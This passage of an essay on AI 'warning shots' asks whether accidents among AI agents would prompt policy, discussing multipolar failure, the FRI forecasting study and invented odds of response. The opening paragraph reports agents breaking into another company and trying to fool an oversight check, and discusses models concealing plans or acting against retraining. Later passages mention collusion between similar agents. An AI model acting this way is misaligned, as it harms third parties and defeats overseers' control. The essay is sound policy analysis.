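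The argument depends heavily on an AI that plans patiently and knows how strong it is. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model that expected to be retrained might act early and badly. Models' abilities are also uneven. In July, OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to break into another company, but they went to great lengths to fool a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Agents that misjudge their situation this badly may well reveal themselves before they are strong enough to win.

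Concealment matters less in a pure interaction failure, because no agent plans the harm or has a reason to hide it. The danger is that the harm arrives too slowly for anyone to notice. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a hypothetical disaster with no clear starting date and no sudden betrayal by an AI. Companies automate their management and production step by step and increasingly trade with one another. Each step is profitable, but people gradually lose the ability to understand or control the resulting system, which eventually uses up resources they need to live.

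Critch's story only works if competition keeps every company moving in the same direction and governments fail to interrupt this for years. In that time, the system would probably cause local harm, such as shortages or pollution. These would be warnings, but people might blame a greedy company or a bad harvest instead of the system.

### Whether concern can grow without an accident

A more optimistic view is that people can understand the danger from argument and evidence alone. Supporters point out that concern about AI has spread quickly, that job losses could create political pressure by themselves, and that politicians would be among the victims if AI escaped control. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone detonated one.

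The nuclear comparison is stronger evidence that governments will recognise a powerful technology than that they will show restraint, since they may race to own it instead. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, and the United States went on to build one. After the war, the Americans and Soviets both said they wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons but could not agree on how.

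The EU passed its AI Act and California passed its law on frontier developers without waiting for a major AI disaster. The EU's code of practice already lists collusion, conflict and miscoordination as sources of risk. Officials can therefore take some action without an accident, although they have made few rules about what happens between companies.

The argument that politicians will act because their own lives are at risk is also weaker for limited failures. A senator may fear extinction but see no personal danger in pricing agents that overcharge motorists. The 2026 polls also showed that most Americans can be worried about AI while few vote on it.

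### What an effective warning would need

People who disagree about warning shots often agree on what an effective one would require. It would have to surprise people and have a visible link to AI. It would have to make them hostile to further development, instead of eager for better AI. Somebody would also need an evident remedy. Failures between agents rarely meet all four conditions:

| Failure | Surprise | Visible link to AI | Hostility to further development | Evident remedy |
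|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents jointly attack a company | Less each time | Strong | Possible | Yes for one developer, unclear for several |
| Trading agents crash a market | Weak, given earlier crashes | Fairly strong, from exchange records | Weak, as people may blame traders | Trading pauses |
| Ordering agents cause a shortage | Strong | Weak at first | Weak at first | Limits on orders, if someone can impose them |
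| Pricing agents keep prices high | Weak | Weak | Weak, as few buyers notice | Disputed |

Earlier cyberattacks suggest that disruption to daily life makes a stronger impression than technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which alarmed security specialists but few others. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States. For the same reason, the shortage of baby formula would make a stronger impression than the Hugging Face attack, which most people could not feel.

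Hostility to further AI development matters most to people who want to halt it, and matters less for measures that govern how agents interact. The Überlingen collision did not turn the public against aviation, but it still led to a common rule for pilots. If companies could prevent a repeat of the shortage by limiting how fast their agents reorder, they could adopt that limit and remain enthusiastic about AI. A remedy that works may even reduce hostility, which is reasonable if the remedy deals with the whole problem.

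Similarity between agents also affects what people can learn from an accident. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs. Heterogeneity in AI Takeoff Scenarios* (2020) that advanced systems will probably be very similar, because copying or adapting a model is far cheaper than training a new one. He expected similar systems to coordinate easily, which would make conflict between them less likely. Similarity could also make collusion easier. If agents are similar, an accident involving one can expose a flaw shared by thousands, and the developer can repair it in all of them. Accidents among very different agents may come sooner and be more varied, but each company can dismiss the others' accidents as irrelevant to its own agents.

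Two works on systems with many agents recommend starting before a catastrophe. Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) asks researchers to study how groups of people can safely delegate to groups of AI systems, as well as how one person can control one system. Stefan Torges, in *Coordination Challenges for Preventing AI Conflict* (2021), argues that systems which faithfully serve their owners could still fail disastrously when they bargain with one another. He wants developers to agree on compatible systems, or build one jointly, while they still can. A small accident might persuade rival developers to talk, but it could equally persuade each of them that the other's agents are dangerous and that it needs stronger agents to oppose them.

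### What forecasters thought an accident would show

People often cite the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that even a terrible accident would change few minds. The study ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The other 11 were worried specialists, whom staff at the study's funder and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

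The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy for at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why the two groups stayed so far apart.

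They also made the same forecast on the assumption that a particular event had happened by 2030. According to a claim that circulates online, the sceptics would move only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of accidents that killed 100,000 people or caused over $10 billion in damage. The 0.25% is real, but it belongs to a question about a single, smaller accident:

| Assumed event | Time spent on forecast | Sceptics' risk estimate | Worried group's risk estimate |
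|---|---|---|---|
| One accident: more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
| Two accidents: at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, then at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| The same two accidents | One hour | 1.3% | 17% |

After an hour's thought, the sceptics' answer for the two accidents was 13 times their starting estimate. Their median probability for these accidents was only 0.25%. Either deaths or damage would be enough for the accidents to count, so two expensive accidents that killed nobody could qualify.

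More importantly, nobody asked the participants whether they would support a new law. A small change in estimated extinction risk doesn't have to mean a small change in policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another believed a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying deserved the same response as a 25% chance.

The answers also combine two opposite effects. An accident suggests that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it may also lead people to take precautions. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and decides after two accidents that the danger is 26 times greater. If she also expects new rules to halve it, her answer is 1.3%. A second sceptic who thinks the danger is 13 times greater and expects no response would also answer 1.3%, so the study's results don't show which sceptics expect a response.

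When the worried group spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk was 37% if the two accidents happened and about 23% if they did not. When they spent an hour, it was 17% if the accidents happened and about 23% if they did not. This change makes sense if they had come to expect a strong response to the accidents. But individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, and the median of 11 people's answers is a weak guide.

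Each group expected to learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The sceptics would look to other superforecasters, and the worried group to five well-known researchers who work on making AI follow human intentions. An accident may therefore persuade many people indirectly, through the experts who interpret it. If those experts publicly disagree about what went wrong, people may keep the views they had.

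The study also offers slight evidence that concern can grow without an accident. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said the reason was growing attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. That attention also followed public warnings. However, this all happened in 2023, before companies used agents widely, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about failures between agents.

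### The odds after one accident and after twenty

An invented example shows how an accident can be likely to get noticed and still be unlikely to produce the right remedy. It uses the five steps from failure to response, and each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the failure | 0.8 | 0.8 |
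| Investigators trace it to its causes | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| It becomes public | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Voters and politicians take it up | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Governments or companies adopt an interaction-level measure | 0.3 | 0.042 |

A single accident has a 4.2% chance of leading to a suitable measure. Politicians take up 14% of accidents, but in more than two-thirds of those cases they do nothing or adopt an unsuitable measure.

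With twenty independent accidents, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁰ ≈ 0.58

This looks much more hopeful, but it assumes that each accident has the same chance regardless of the others. That is doubtful, and the error could go either way:

| Assumption about the twenty accidents | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Each has a 0.042 chance, independently | 0.58 |
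| There is an even chance that opponents block every measure; otherwise each accident has a 0.084 chance | 0.41 |
| Each accident has four-fifths of the previous one's chance, as people get used to them | 0.19 |
| Each accident's chance is 0.005 higher than the previous one's, as investigators and campaigners learn | 0.85 |

In all four rows, the first accident has an average chance of 0.042 of bringing action. The second row is lower than the first because the same obstacle can keep all twenty accidents from bringing action. Accidents can also be linked because the agents are similar. Twenty failures with one shared cause may look like a single problem that one developer can fix, or they may convince people that the cause is general.

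Unlike an average accident, a limited catastrophe that killed hundreds of people would certainly be noticed and become public. Suppose there were a 0.9 chance that investigators traced it and a 0.9 chance that politicians then took it up. The overall chance of action would rise to about 0.24, even if the chance of the last step, producing a workable rule on how agents from different companies should deal with one another, stayed at 0.3. Severity makes the early steps more likely, but it does not produce that rule.

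### Hoping for an accident or preparing for one

Some people who fear much larger disasters say they hope for a small one first. The most obvious objection is that they are hoping for strangers to die. This hope also gives people who want strict rules a reason to welcome the kind of disaster they say they want to prevent, and the public would be right to distrust them.

Someone who judges actions only by their results could accept a hundred deaths to prevent a million, but only if they were confident that those deaths would prevent the larger disaster. If each accident has a 0.042 chance of leading to a measure, it would take about 24 accidents on average to get one. At 100 deaths per accident, that would be about 2,400 deaths, and the measure might still fail to prevent the larger disaster. Anyone who knows how to prevent one of these accidents should do so.

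People can expect an accident and prepare for it without wanting one, as cities do with earthquakes. The obvious way to prepare is to write proposals while nobody is in a hurry. In the invented example, if a ready proposal raised the probability of the last step from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of success after one accident would double to 0.084, and the number of independent accidents needed for a better-than-even chance would fall from 17 to 8.

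*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, already proposes a response to the danger that worries them most. The agreement would stop countries from developing dangerous new AI abilities but keep current, safe uses available. Because it would leave many of today's agents in use, failures between them need a separate proposal.

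Such a proposal could be short. Lawmakers could prepare a clause extending incident reporting to outside agents. Companies could agree in advance on who may suspend a shared service and which investigators may see both sides' records. They could also publish what they would do after particular events, such as agents from two firms disabling a service that people depend on. A promise made before an accident is harder to explain away, although a company can still break it.

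Testers can also create some of the evidence without harming anyone. They could let several companies' ordering agents run a simulated food supply while officials and journalists watch. The sceptics in the forecasting study generally gave more weight to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. Critics could fairly call a simulation artificial, so testers would need to use the same agents and permissions that companies actually use.

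People who have prepared a plan may apply it to the first accident that gives them an excuse, as the Iraq example also illustrates. A proposal should therefore state in advance which kind of failure it would prevent, so that others can check whether an accident fits. For example, if agents from one company break into a server, that accident is poor evidence for a rule on exchanges between companies, even if the rule is a good idea.
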